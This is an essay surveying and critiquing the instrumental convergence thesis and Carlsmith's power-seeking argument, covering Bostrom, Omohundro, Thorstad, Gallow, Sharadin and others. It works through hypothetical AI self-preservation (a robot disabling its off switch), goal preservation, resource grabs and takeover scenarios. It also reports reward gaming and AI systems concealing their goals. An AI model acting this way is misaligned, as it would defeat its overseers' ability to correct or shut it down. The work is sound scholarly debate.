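# Critiques of the instrumental convergence thesis: circular reasoning, false analogy and weak induction

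## The thesis, the argument built on it and the three charges

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. For example, a mathematician and a smuggler want different things, but both have a use for money. Since about 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have used the thesis to predict how very capable AI systems might behave when nobody knows what those systems will want. Some have also used it to argue that such systems could permanently take power away from humanity. Critics charge that the case for the thesis is true only by definition, relies on bad analogies, or generalises from a few chosen examples.

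### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have "drives", by which he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems will try to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, keep themselves from harm and acquire resources. His stock example, which he explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standard and it will act to prevent it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) later condensed this argument.

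The words "unless explicitly counteracted" make Omohundro's claim one about defaults. He predicted that advanced systems will behave badly if their designers do nothing to prevent it. A single well-behaved system therefore does not refute him, since its designers may have intervened.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea and gave it its present name. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, but people don't have a drive to do it. He defined instrumental values as convergent if attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of possible goals and circumstances, which implies that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His 2014 book has nearly the same sentence but ends it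 with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", as quoted by John Danaher in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The strength of the claim varies slightly within the 2012 paper, because just before the definition Bostrom writes "almost any intelligent agent" rather than "many".

He named five such values, and attached exceptions to them that later summaries tend to drop:

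- Self-preservation. If a goal reaches into the future, an agent that is still around can go on working for it. Software that can copy itself may care little about any one copy, though.
- Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent that keeps its present final goal is more likely to bring it about. It might still change that goal to win the trust of a partner, or to save the cost of storing a part of it that will hardly ever matter.
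- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning makes for better decisions. An agent with reliable expert advice at hand may not need it, and thinking has costs of its own.
- Better technology, meaning more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. Here too the agent must set the gain against the cost of getting the technology and learning to use it.
- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter, energy and computing power could serve almost any goal. Agents without that technology, or with rivals who got there first, may find expansion not worth the price.

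Bostrom made his boldest prediction about what he calls a singleton, a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals or opposition. He argued that, for an extremely wide range of final goals, a singleton would have instrumental reason to acquire resources without limit, because self-copying space probes would make each further gain take so little effort that even a marginal benefit would justify it. The thesis alone does not establish whether any AI system will ever be in that position.

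### Expected utility and orthogonality

Much of the literature describes agents with a piece of machinery from economics. A utility function *u* assigns each outcome a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An expected-utility maximiser weighs each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × u(outcome)

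Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it will win from now on, there is a 50% chance that its operator will switch it off for good tonight, and it will win 100 games if it stays on. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. Disabling the switch guarantees survival, but the effort means 10 fewer wins, so the expected utility is 90. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore disables the switch. The calculation is the same if its utility is the number of theorems it proves, and this is most of the intuition behind the thesis. If its goal is to be switched off by morning, however, it leaves the switch alone. Defenders accept exceptions of this kind, which is why they refer to a wide range of goals rather than all goals.

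Arguments for the thesis rely on expected-utility theory to different degrees, so an objection to that theory damages some of them far more than others. Omohundro relied on it heavily, citing a theorem that an agent is open to exploitation if it does not behave as if it maximised expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. He argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws. The philosopher Christian Tarsney also models agents as maximisers in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), but he is sceptical that exploitation arguments justify doing so. He treats maximisation as a substantive assumption about how an agent chooses means, one that leaves open what the agent ultimately wants. Joseph Carlsmith, whose argument appears below, tries to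 avoid utility functions altogether.

The thesis usually appears alongside another of Bostrom's, the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A very intelligent system could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some weak constraints; for example, a very dim system could not hold very complicated goals. His claim is about which agents are possible, not which ones engineers could easily build.

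Orthogonality is meant to block the hopeful reply that any system clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report a challenge to it from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who accept orthogonality for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. But Müller and Cannon argue that a system that threatened humanity would need a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that a system with that ability would seek ethical coherence. Bales et al. reply that history offers clear examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. If that combination is common among humans, it is hard to see why it should be unlikely in machines.

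### Three claims in one sentence

Bostrom's definition turns on the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cuts the sentence in two at that word and then adds a stronger claim, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs. Under plainer names, the claims are these:

- The usefulness claim: certain means would help with most final goals, in most situations, if the agent had them. Thorstad calls this Goal Realization.
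- The pursuit claim: most intelligent agents would in fact go after those means. This is his Goal Pursuit.
- The catastrophic claim: most intelligent agents would go after those means so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. This is his Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Thorstad and Bostrom both write "a wide range" instead of the "most" used in these versions. "A wide range" is vaguer and hard to test, and Tarsney also replaces it. He counts a goal as convergent if an instrumentally rational agent would be more likely than not to pursue it when the agent's goals are drawn at random from a probability distribution that favours no outcome in advance.

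The usefulness claim is about goals and means, and could be true even if no agents existed. The pursuit claim is a prediction about how agents behave, and the catastrophic claim adds how far that behavior goes. The catastrophic claim implies the pursuit claim, but the usefulness claim implies neither without a further premise. The chess robot shows why. Suppose that disabling the switch means giving up 60 games instead of 10. Staying on is as useful to the robot as before, but disabling the switch now comes to 40 games, compared with 50 for leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. Even if the robot has to give up only 10 games and does disable the switch, that is much less extreme than disempowering everybody who might ever build another.

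Authors disagree about which of these claims to call "instrumental convergence". Bales and colleagues, for instance, use the name for the view that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals, then add that we might therefore expect advanced systems to pursue them. So a defender who calls the thesis obvious and a critic who calls it unproven can both be right, if the defender means that the subgoals are useful and the critic means that advanced systems will pursue them.

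### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known argument built on the thesis is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It starts from the hypothesis that suitably intelligent, planning agents will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. Power here is roughly the ability to bring outcomes about, and it replaces Bostrom's list of convergent goals. Tarsney points out that many if not all of those proposed goals fit under power, since a dead agent has no power to pursue its goals, while resources, information and intelligence add to an agent's power. Carlsmith worries about power-seeking because it differs from an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

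Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of six conditional probabilities. In April 2021 he put that product at about 5 per cent by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Thorstad holds that the usual defences of steps 3 and 4 rely on the thesis, and that steps 5 and 6 need the catastrophic claim.

| Step | Carlsmith's claim, for the period up to 2070 | What it takes from the thesis |
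|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans. | Nothing |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. | Nothing |
| 3 | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive to deploy anyway. | The usefulness claim (few useful goals exist for which power is no help), with pursuit taken for granted |
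| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. | The pursuit claim |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking adds up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. | The catastrophic claim |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. | A judgement of value, which Thorstad writes into the catastrophic claim |

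Carlsmith's argument requires less in one respect than Thorstad's reconstruction suggests. Steps 4 and 5 concern *some* deployed systems and the harm that accumulates across them. A few such systems would be enough, as would a great many that each took a little power. The argument doesn't require that most possible agents would seek to rule the world. The broad claims about most agents matter because they give a reason to expect that some deployed systems will seek power. If most agents would seek power on that scale, a developer who cannot tell what goals its system has would have reason to be alarmed. Without the broad claims, the argument would have to rest on the particular goals that real systems are likely to acquire.

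Tarsney lists two further premises that the argument needs to get from a default tendency to seek power to a catastrophe. The first is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained the tendency out of it. The second is that a superhuman agent that values power would be a danger to humanity. He is unsure about the first, because aligning AI systems (giving them the goals their makers intend) may turn out not to be so hard.

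### What the three charges mean

A circular argument assumes its conclusion as one of its premises, openly or in disguise. It can be valid, but it gives no one who doubted the conclusion a reason to accept it. Often the assumption is hidden in a definition. If "power" just means whatever helps an agent reach its goals, then power helps agents reach their goals by definition, but it remains to be shown that computers, money or an intact off-switch count as power for a given agent. If an "intelligent agent" is by definition one that takes every useful means, the pursuit claim follows at once from the usefulness claim, and the remaining question is whether anybody will build such an agent.

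In an argument from analogy, one thing has features F and G, another has F, and so the second probably has G too. The argument fails when F does not cause G, or when the second thing lacks another feature that does. Carlsmith describes an argument that the fate of chimpanzees lies in human hands because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. He replies that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems. He still finds the comparison suggestive, but "far from airtight". The thesis itself raises the same concern. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro's later restatement of it, likens the subgoals of AI systems to human and animal drives. Bales and colleagues report Ben Goertzel's suggestion that the thesis seems plausible largely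 because people imagine machines in their own image.

Weak induction is generalising from a sample that is too small or was selected in a way that affects the result. Writers illustrating convergence will naturally choose goals that more resources plainly help to achieve, such as making paperclips or proving theorems. Ten examples chosen this way are hardly better evidence than one. It also matters which population the sample is supposed to represent. According to Bales and colleagues, Goertzel argues that human intentions, technical limits and training methods will constrain the goals of future systems. A claim may therefore hold for most possible goals but not for the goals that AI developers actually produce, or vice versa.

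All three charges are aimed at arguments, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Someone who infers from a single white swan that most swans are white has reasoned badly, even though most swans are white. Tarsney observes that two of the leading critics, Thorstad and J. Dmitri Gallow, make a mainly negative case, in which they find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but do not claim to have refuted it. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the catastrophic claim. A reader he persuades should return to the probability the claim had before those arguments were made, which need not be near zero.

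Showing that the thesis is false takes a different kind of evidence, such as agents for whom the supposedly convergent means are useless, or agents who would benefit from them but don't pursue them. The thesis is a claim about most agents, so one exception doesn't refute it. Bales and colleagues, for example, grant that resources and foresight do little for an agent whose goal is to do nothing. A critic has to show that such exceptions are common, either among possible agents or among the ones people are likely to build.

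## Arguments from definitions: is the case circular?

Critics of the thesis seldom explicitly accuse its defenders of circular reasoning. Gallow comes close in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he calls one version of the claim tautological. One participant in an online debate about AI risk did say it is circular to assume that goals are unbounded by default and then conclude that bounded goals are very hard to get. Otherwise, a reader has to piece the charge together from several texts. The premises might assume the conclusion in four places: the definition of power, the step from "useful" to "pursued", the idea of a rational agent, and defenders' use of misalignment and power-seeking to support each other.

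### When power means getting what you want

Carlsmith remarks that power is, almost by definition, useful for accomplishing objectives. Gallow agrees that this follows from some definitions of power, but thinks those definitions make the claim worthless.

The claim that more power is always useful is safest when power is defined as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs. By definition, a cost-free ability can't be bad to have, and an ability to pursue your ends helps you achieve them. But cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are always useful in the same sense, and nobody should conclude from this that superintelligent robots will spend their time with birthday candles or dancing the Macarena.

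Power in this sense also depends on what the agent wants. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we don't know. We therefore don't know what she would count as a cost or which abilities would serve her, so we can't say what power would be for her. If she wanted to write palindromes, power might be a good dictionary. The definition also gives no reason to think that Sia can gain power only if humans lose it.

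Carlsmith's own definition of power, roughly the ability to bring outcomes about, doesn't mention costs, which may be why he needs the "almost". A defender who wants the claim to be informative about the world has to tie power to things that an observer can recognise without knowing the agent's goals. One proposal, which Gallow finds in several formal treatments, is that power means having more options. This makes the claim informative, but it might be false. Choosing among more options takes longer, and it isn't irrational to prefer a curated list. Having more options than everybody else can also cause resentment and competition, which an agent may reasonably want to avoid.

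Another proposal averages over goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalises power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises a closely related version by Alex Turner and colleagues, in which the power of a state is its average value across a wide range of reward functions (a reward function scores what happens to an agent, much as a utility function does). Suppose the only possible goals are to be a novelist, a racing driver or a monk, and all three are equally likely. Someone who starts out rich has chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of achieving them, and someone who starts out poor has chances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. The averages are about 0.63 and 0.4, so the rich starting point has more power, even though someone who wants to be a monk has a better chance starting out poor.

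This definition still guarantees that a more powerful position is better on average for the goals on the list, but not that being rich, or being switched on, is a powerful position. That depends on what the world allows and which goals are on the list. If the list included three kinds of monk, the poor starting point would count as more powerful. The tautology is therefore harmless, and the real dispute is now about the choice of goals and environments. Tarsney, who also formalises both convergence and power, finds at least an element of truth in the convergence claim, but warns that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power.

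The greater danger is that an argument establishes its claim about one kind of power and then draws a conclusion about another. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, call this "a pun on power" and separate three senses of the word:

| Sense | Meaning | Example | Would an AI system with a distant goal seek it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource control | Control over resources that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions | The President of the United States | Unclear |
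| Goal robustness | Being well placed to reach one fixed goal, whatever happens along the way | Holding the centre of the board in chess; carrying taxi money in case the bus breaks down | Almost always |
| Goal-agnostic power | Being well placed to reach many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has | Staying alive; to a lesser degree, having money | Not for its own sake, since the agent knows its own goal |

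Robustness is useful almost by definition. An agent with a distant goal will generally want plans that survive surprises, except in odd cases, such as when a fragile plan offers a small chance of extreme success. But what makes a plan robust depends on the goal and on what the agent can already do. For example, money is little help to someone who wants to be a Catholic monk, and a PhD in finance is little help to someone who wants a part in a Hollywood film.

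Resource control is the sense of power that matters for catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from robustness. Levinstein and Rushing point out that most people would take an easy $10 million, while many would avoid becoming president because the job interferes with so much else. They describe cases where seizing control would be among a system's best options, for instance if it saw humans, or a rival system that humans might build, as a real threat to its survival, or if it needed large quantities of a raw material that humans also need. In other cases it might prefer to keep people around to trade with, particularly if it had no physical presence of its own. Their personal estimate is 25 per cent that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. They base this estimate on the goals and circumstances a system might have, not on the definition of power.

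Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Bostrom's list, because he names particular things, such as technology and matter, and argues for each separately. The tautology charge damages only arguments that use the definition as evidence.

### From useful to pursued

Even if money, computing power and the rest would be useful to most agents, most agents might not pursue them. The chess robot, for example, wouldn't disable its switch when doing so meant giving up too many games. Gallow uses himself as another example. Being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway.

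In terms of expected utility, an agent should pursue something only if the attempt beats everything else it could do:

p × u(success) + (1 − p) × u(failure) > EU(best alternative)

Here p is the chance of success, and both utilities include any downsides of making the attempt. Suppose Gallow rates success at 100, a failed attempt at −20 for the wasted years, and staying in philosophy at 30. With a 1 per cent chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−20) = −18.8, so he stays in philosophy. According to the usefulness claim, success would be good for him, but the claim leaves out the probability of success, the harm from failure and the value of the alternative.

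Gallow argues that the common phrase "will be incentivised" obscures the gap. If Sia "will be incentivised" to acquire resources, this could mean that resources would be valuable to her if she got them, or that it would be rational for her to go and get them. He calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which the arguer defends the first meaning when challenged but relies on the second to predict what Sia will do.

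If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, infers that AI systems will pursue certain strategies from the claim that those strategies are useful. It argues that an AI system's instrumental goals are easier to predict than its final goals, because many dangerous strategies are useful for the vast majority of final goals. Drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel sometimes. The inference from useful to pursued works well for drivers because a car with an empty tank doesn't arrive and filling it takes five minutes, but calling fuel "useful" doesn't imply either fact. Drivers don't seize oil refineries, even though doing so would also secure a supply of petrol.

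Defenders can reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources, technology and better reasoning at much lower cost than a philosopher could, so it would be more willing to acquire them. Gallow says he has heard this reply in conversation. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the costs are low for Sia is assuming something about her desires. The orthogonality thesis is supposed to rule out such armchair claims. A defender can't insist that Sia might want anything and also assume that she won't mind what acquiring resources involves.

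This answer seems right about some drawbacks but too hasty about others. If Sia cares about the people or forests that stand in the way, being cleverer doesn't by itself make her care less. But the main drawbacks of trying to become a billionaire include the years it takes and the likelihood of failure, and losing those years would set back almost any project that needs time. A system that could do the same thing in an afternoon, with near certainty, would give up far less, whatever its project was. So for many goals, greater capability makes an agent more likely to pursue what would be useful, but it doesn't guarantee this for every goal. Thorstad focuses on the remaining cases, arguing that an agent usually has several goals and may refuse to rob a bank even if it could get away with it.

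Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes a related but stronger claim, that different goals lead to similar strategies, and increasingly so as agents become more efficient at choosing means. It gives the example of two very powerful chess engines, which are more likely to solve a problem in the same way. But both engines have the same goal, winning at chess, so the example shows that skilled agents with a shared goal choose similar strategies, while the thesis is about agents with different goals.

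### What it takes to promote a goal

The word "useful" needs an explanation of its own. In Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the argument for convergence depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal, and defenders have left that to intuition. He reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals.
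2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are.
3. So a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources, almost whatever its goals are.

The argument is valid, and Sharadin, like nearly everyone, accepts the first premise. Sharadin says the second needs more scrutiny, because the conclusion might be a reason to build a bunker or to stop building such systems. The second premise sounds obvious because an agent can sell spare energy and spend the money on whatever it wants.

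On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. But more likely than what? Philosophers have tried three baselines, and Sharadin tests them on an academic called Artie:

- *Compared with doing nothing.* Artie will get a job at Princeton as long as he doesn't pester anyone about his application. Doing nothing is the way to get the job, but it can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal.
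- *Compared with not doing the thing in question.* Artie is certain to get the job if he writes to the chair of the department, and equally certain if he writes to the dean. If he didn't write to the chair he would write to the dean. Writing to the chair therefore adds nothing to his chances, and the account has to say that an action which guarantees success doesn't promote it.
- *Compared with the chances just beforehand.* Artie now wants tenure. He has a 0.95 chance if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes sporadically and 0.001 if he never publishes. He is conscientious, so the probabilities that he will adopt these three habits are 0.88, 0.1 and 0.02. His overall chance is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 0.911. Publishing sporadically would bring it down to 0.75, so it counts as working against tenure, which is absurd.

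The repair Sharadin favours is to drop the fixed baseline and always compare two actions. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if and only if the goal is more likely given A than given B:

P(goal | A) > P(goal | B)

Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes Artie's goal, and publishing sporadically rather than regularly doesn't. That is what we wanted to say all along.

Once promotion is a comparison, so are the reasons that depend on it, and this changes what the argument can prove. Suppose Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, almost whatever he wants. You need to worry about him only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but a system would rarely have to choose between those two. Sharadin suggests, only half seriously, that we could give every agent a basic income. The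 frightening version of the claim is that acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin says this is simply false. A dollar is as useful to him as a million if he wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store, and the million gets in the way if he wants to be middle-class.

Bostrom's favourite examples, such as calculating the digits of pi, are open-ended goals, for which more resources are always useful. Sharadin has two replies. The first is that Bostrom needs to show that most superintelligent agents will have open-ended goals, and hasn't. The second is that trying to get extreme resources may be worse than trying to get moderate ones, even if having them would be better, because the attempt is harder and can fail in more devastating ways. This is the same point as Gallow's billionaire example, and it has the same weakness, since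 the difficulty should matter less as the agent becomes more capable. The first reply seems stronger. If a defender answers it by assuming that the goals in question need enormous resources, then the danger comes from the goals assumed at the start, whereas the argument was supposed to work almost whatever the agent wanted.

A defender might say that a million dollars makes buying the gum very slightly more certain, and that a ruthless maximiser would care about the difference. The comparison with moderate resources then depends on how the agent treats tiny gains in probability, which the definition of promotion can't settle.

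Sharadin also considers an account of promotion based on fit rather than probability, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99 per cent of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half. Being richer doesn't improve the fit unless wealth is part of the goal, so Sharadin finds no support for the second premise here either.

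This half of his case is weaker. By the same standard, buying a train ticket to Paris doesn't promote the goal of being in Paris, because a traveller who has a ticket but is still at home is no closer to being there. If we count what the ticket leads to, we must also count what Sia's resources lead to, which may be a lot more sand counted. If we don't, the account rules out power stations as means for the same reason it rules out train tickets. Sharadin notes that supporters of the account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, which brings back the comparison between extreme and moderate resources.

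Even a successful argument of this form would only show that agents have *a* reason to acquire extreme resources. Sharadin thinks that such reasons, if they exist, are likely to be very weak. A reason that is outweighed in every decision would satisfy his third line, but we could not use it to predict behaviour.

### What "rational agent" takes for granted

The pursuit claim is about what agents do, so it needs a premise about agents. Some texts supply that premise by definition. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* says that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term than "intelligence", and treats an intelligent agent as an efficient one. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't establish how the systems that companies build will behave.

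The economic idea of a maximising agent can cause a similar confusion. Levinstein and Rushing observe that an ingenious enough theorist can represent nearly any behaviour as maximising expected utility. In this sense, even a thermostat or a man who sleeps all day maximises something. An argument about power needs more than this, so they explicitly assume agents that plan, look beyond the immediate future, adapt their means to the situation and keep fairly consistent desires over time. They think we are quite unlikely to end up only with systems that lack goals, because there is economic pressure to build systems that pursue goals well.

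Their approach isn't circular, because they state the premise and give a reason for it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, likewise sets out goal-directedness as the first premise of the argument for existential risk and lists the reasons people give for it: goal-directed behaviour is likely to be economically valuable, and training may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it. Those are claims about markets and machine learning, and evidence could count against them.

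Some defenders have tried to do without any such premise. They argue that convergence is a fact about reality, or about the space of possible plans, and does not depend on how an AI system thinks. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on power-seeking, responds to this idea in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, where he quotes a 2023 argument by Rob Bensinger. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with some weighting by length, knowing only that it would achieve some enormously ambitious goal, such as a fast-running emulation of a human brain. He says that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, and he attributes the danger to the task.

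Turner points out that this is a different claim from instrumental convergence. The thesis says that most *goals* favour similar actions, while Bensinger says that most *plans* that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Turner also denies that Bensinger has left the AI system out, because drawing plans at random, weighting them by length and discarding the failures is itself a way of choosing plans. A system with an aversion to lying would choose differently from one that hates people. How much success a system must give up to stay safe depends on the world, and if there is no safe way to do a task, the danger is in the task. Otherwise, the danger depends on whether the system will accept a lower chance of success, which is a fact about the system.

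A commenter on the article thought Turner had proved too little. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, and you try to shut it with more than 55 per cent of the particles on the left, you will fail because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. This explanation holds even though some elaborate device could in principle work the door fast enough to sort the particles. Similarly, if nearly all successful plans were deadly, that might be a good first explanation of why a real system's plan turned out to be deadly, even though a carefully built system could avoid such a plan.

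The comparison is fair within limits, and the commenter doesn't claim to know whether AI systems resemble the gas. Ordinary gas has no tendency to sort itself, but developers train AI systems on human text and then select for behaviour that people approve of, so the systems' plans are hardly random draws. Whether that selection is strong enough depends on training, so the space of plans alone can't settle the matter.

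### The timing problem

Second, writers on convergence often assume that rational agents keep their goals. Omohundro and Bostrom thought this followed from rationality, since keeping a goal makes an agent more likely to achieve it. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that it follows.

They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to the ends you have, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis is about means, and its partner, the orthogonality thesis, leaves open which ends an agent has. So a defender has to show that giving up a goal is a failure to take the means to some end. These critics argue that giving up a goal is never such a failure.

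Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing the button, wakes up no longer wanting the wall blue, and leaves it unfinished. She worked on the wall for as long as she wanted it blue, so she never failed to do what a goal required while she had it.

Southan and colleagues anticipate what they call the delay objection, which is that she went wrong when she ignored the button. At that moment she still wanted a blue wall and knew there wouldn't be one unless she kept wanting it, so the objection is that she rejected a necessary means to her goal. They agree that a rational agent normally mustn't arrange to lack the means it will need later. But they make an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal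 by the time it fails to achieve it.

One critic, in an online discussion of the paper, replied that this puts the mistake in the wrong place. According to the critic, an agent is irrational about means if it passes over something its present goal requires, whether or not it still has that goal when the wall stays white.

Other readers put the objection in mathematical terms. Let V₀ be the agent's present goal, Vₜ the goal it will have at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. Two agents could then add up the future differently:

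- Agent A maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ), judging every future moment by the goal it has now.
- Agent B maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), judging each moment by the goal it will have then.

Suppose two actions each produce 10 paperclips today, but the second also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes. Suppose too that the agent will make another 10 paperclips tomorrow if it still has its original goal. Agent A expects 20 paperclips from the first action and 10 from the second, so it keeps its goal, while agent B need not. But as one reader noted, agent B has a strange incentive to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy, if it can.

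Southan answered that the argument is only that an agent which gives up its goal breaks no rule of instrumental rationality. It is not about any particular utility function, is not a prediction of what agents will do, and is compatible with the view that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it. When another reader said that something you don't care about achieving is hardly a goal, Southan agreed that the nature of goals was the issue. The paper's argument depends on a broad definition of a goal as an end the agent intends to bring about, which need not involve anything like a human desire.

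The objection may well be correct for this broad notion, but that does little to weaken the defender's case. The maximiser in the convergence literature assigns utilities to whole outcomes, including what happens next week. An agent of that kind is agent A, for which the value of keeping its goal can be calculated. The timing problem does show that taking suitable means to one's ends doesn't entail judging the future by one's present goal. That is a separate assumption, so someone who expects real systems to guard their goals has to explain why those systems will resemble agent A.

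Two points favour the defender. First, Gallow, though critical of the wider thesis, finds that rational agents with randomly drawn desires do have some bias towards preserving them. Second, one of the online critics suggested a reason that doesn't depend on rationality as such: humans are roughly like agent A, current AI systems seem to be a bit like it too, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that an argument based on today's systems loses what made the original thesis attractive, which was that it covered any superintelligence, however alien.

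### Misalignment and power-seeking as evidence for each other

No single author states the fourth circle in full. It appears when one puts two parts of the case for catastrophe side by side.

The first part is the usual defence of Carlsmith's third step, as Thorstad reports it: alignment is hard because few useful goals exist for which power is no help. *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* takes a similar line. It grants that specifying the right goal, and getting a system to carry that goal over to new situations, might look like ordinary engineering problems, then argues that much of the real difficulty comes from the way powerful means-end reasoning makes systems behave. The second part runs the other way. Thorstad calls it the argument from misalignment:

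1. Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents.
2. There are certain things, such as power, that misaligned agents would probably pursue so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.
3. So a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things that far.

If the only reason to believe that alignment is hard is that agents tend to want power, and the only reason to believe that agents will take power is that alignment is hard, then neither belief has independent support. Thorstad doesn't accuse anyone of reasoning this way, and the argument isn't strictly circular, because it begins with the usefulness claim and ends with the much stronger catastrophic claim. The extra strength comes from the second premise, which is already the catastrophic claim with the word "misaligned" added.

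How much the word "misaligned" adds depends on its definition. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whom Thorstad quotes, call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would qualify, and nobody expects such a system to overthrow governments. One could instead define a misaligned system as one that would seize power given the chance. The second premise would then be true by definition, but the first would become very hard to establish. Thorstad argues that the case needs a much more severe degree of misalignment than in the green tea example, and that this degree needs its own evidence.

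There is independent evidence for the first premise, at least in its mild form. Some of it comes from mis-specified rewards. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes along with it. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Other researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick when released. The system turned the red brick on its end and let go.

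A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is specified correctly, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another, trained in dense woodland, learned to chop trees as fast as it could and went on to deforest places where trees were scarce.

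None of these findings depends on the assumption that power is useful to most agents. The researchers saw systems acquire goals that nobody intended, and they would have seen the same thing if the convergence thesis were false. So the argument for the first premise is not circular.

Another common reason for expecting alignment to be hard is that developers may fail to detect bad goals because a system that has them would hide them. This reason is less independent of the instrumental convergence thesis. Detection is hard partly because large models are hard to interpret, which assumes nothing about power. But a system that hides its goals to protect them is already pursuing a convergent instrumental goal, so citing such concealment as a reason to believe the thesis is circular unless it has been observed in real systems.

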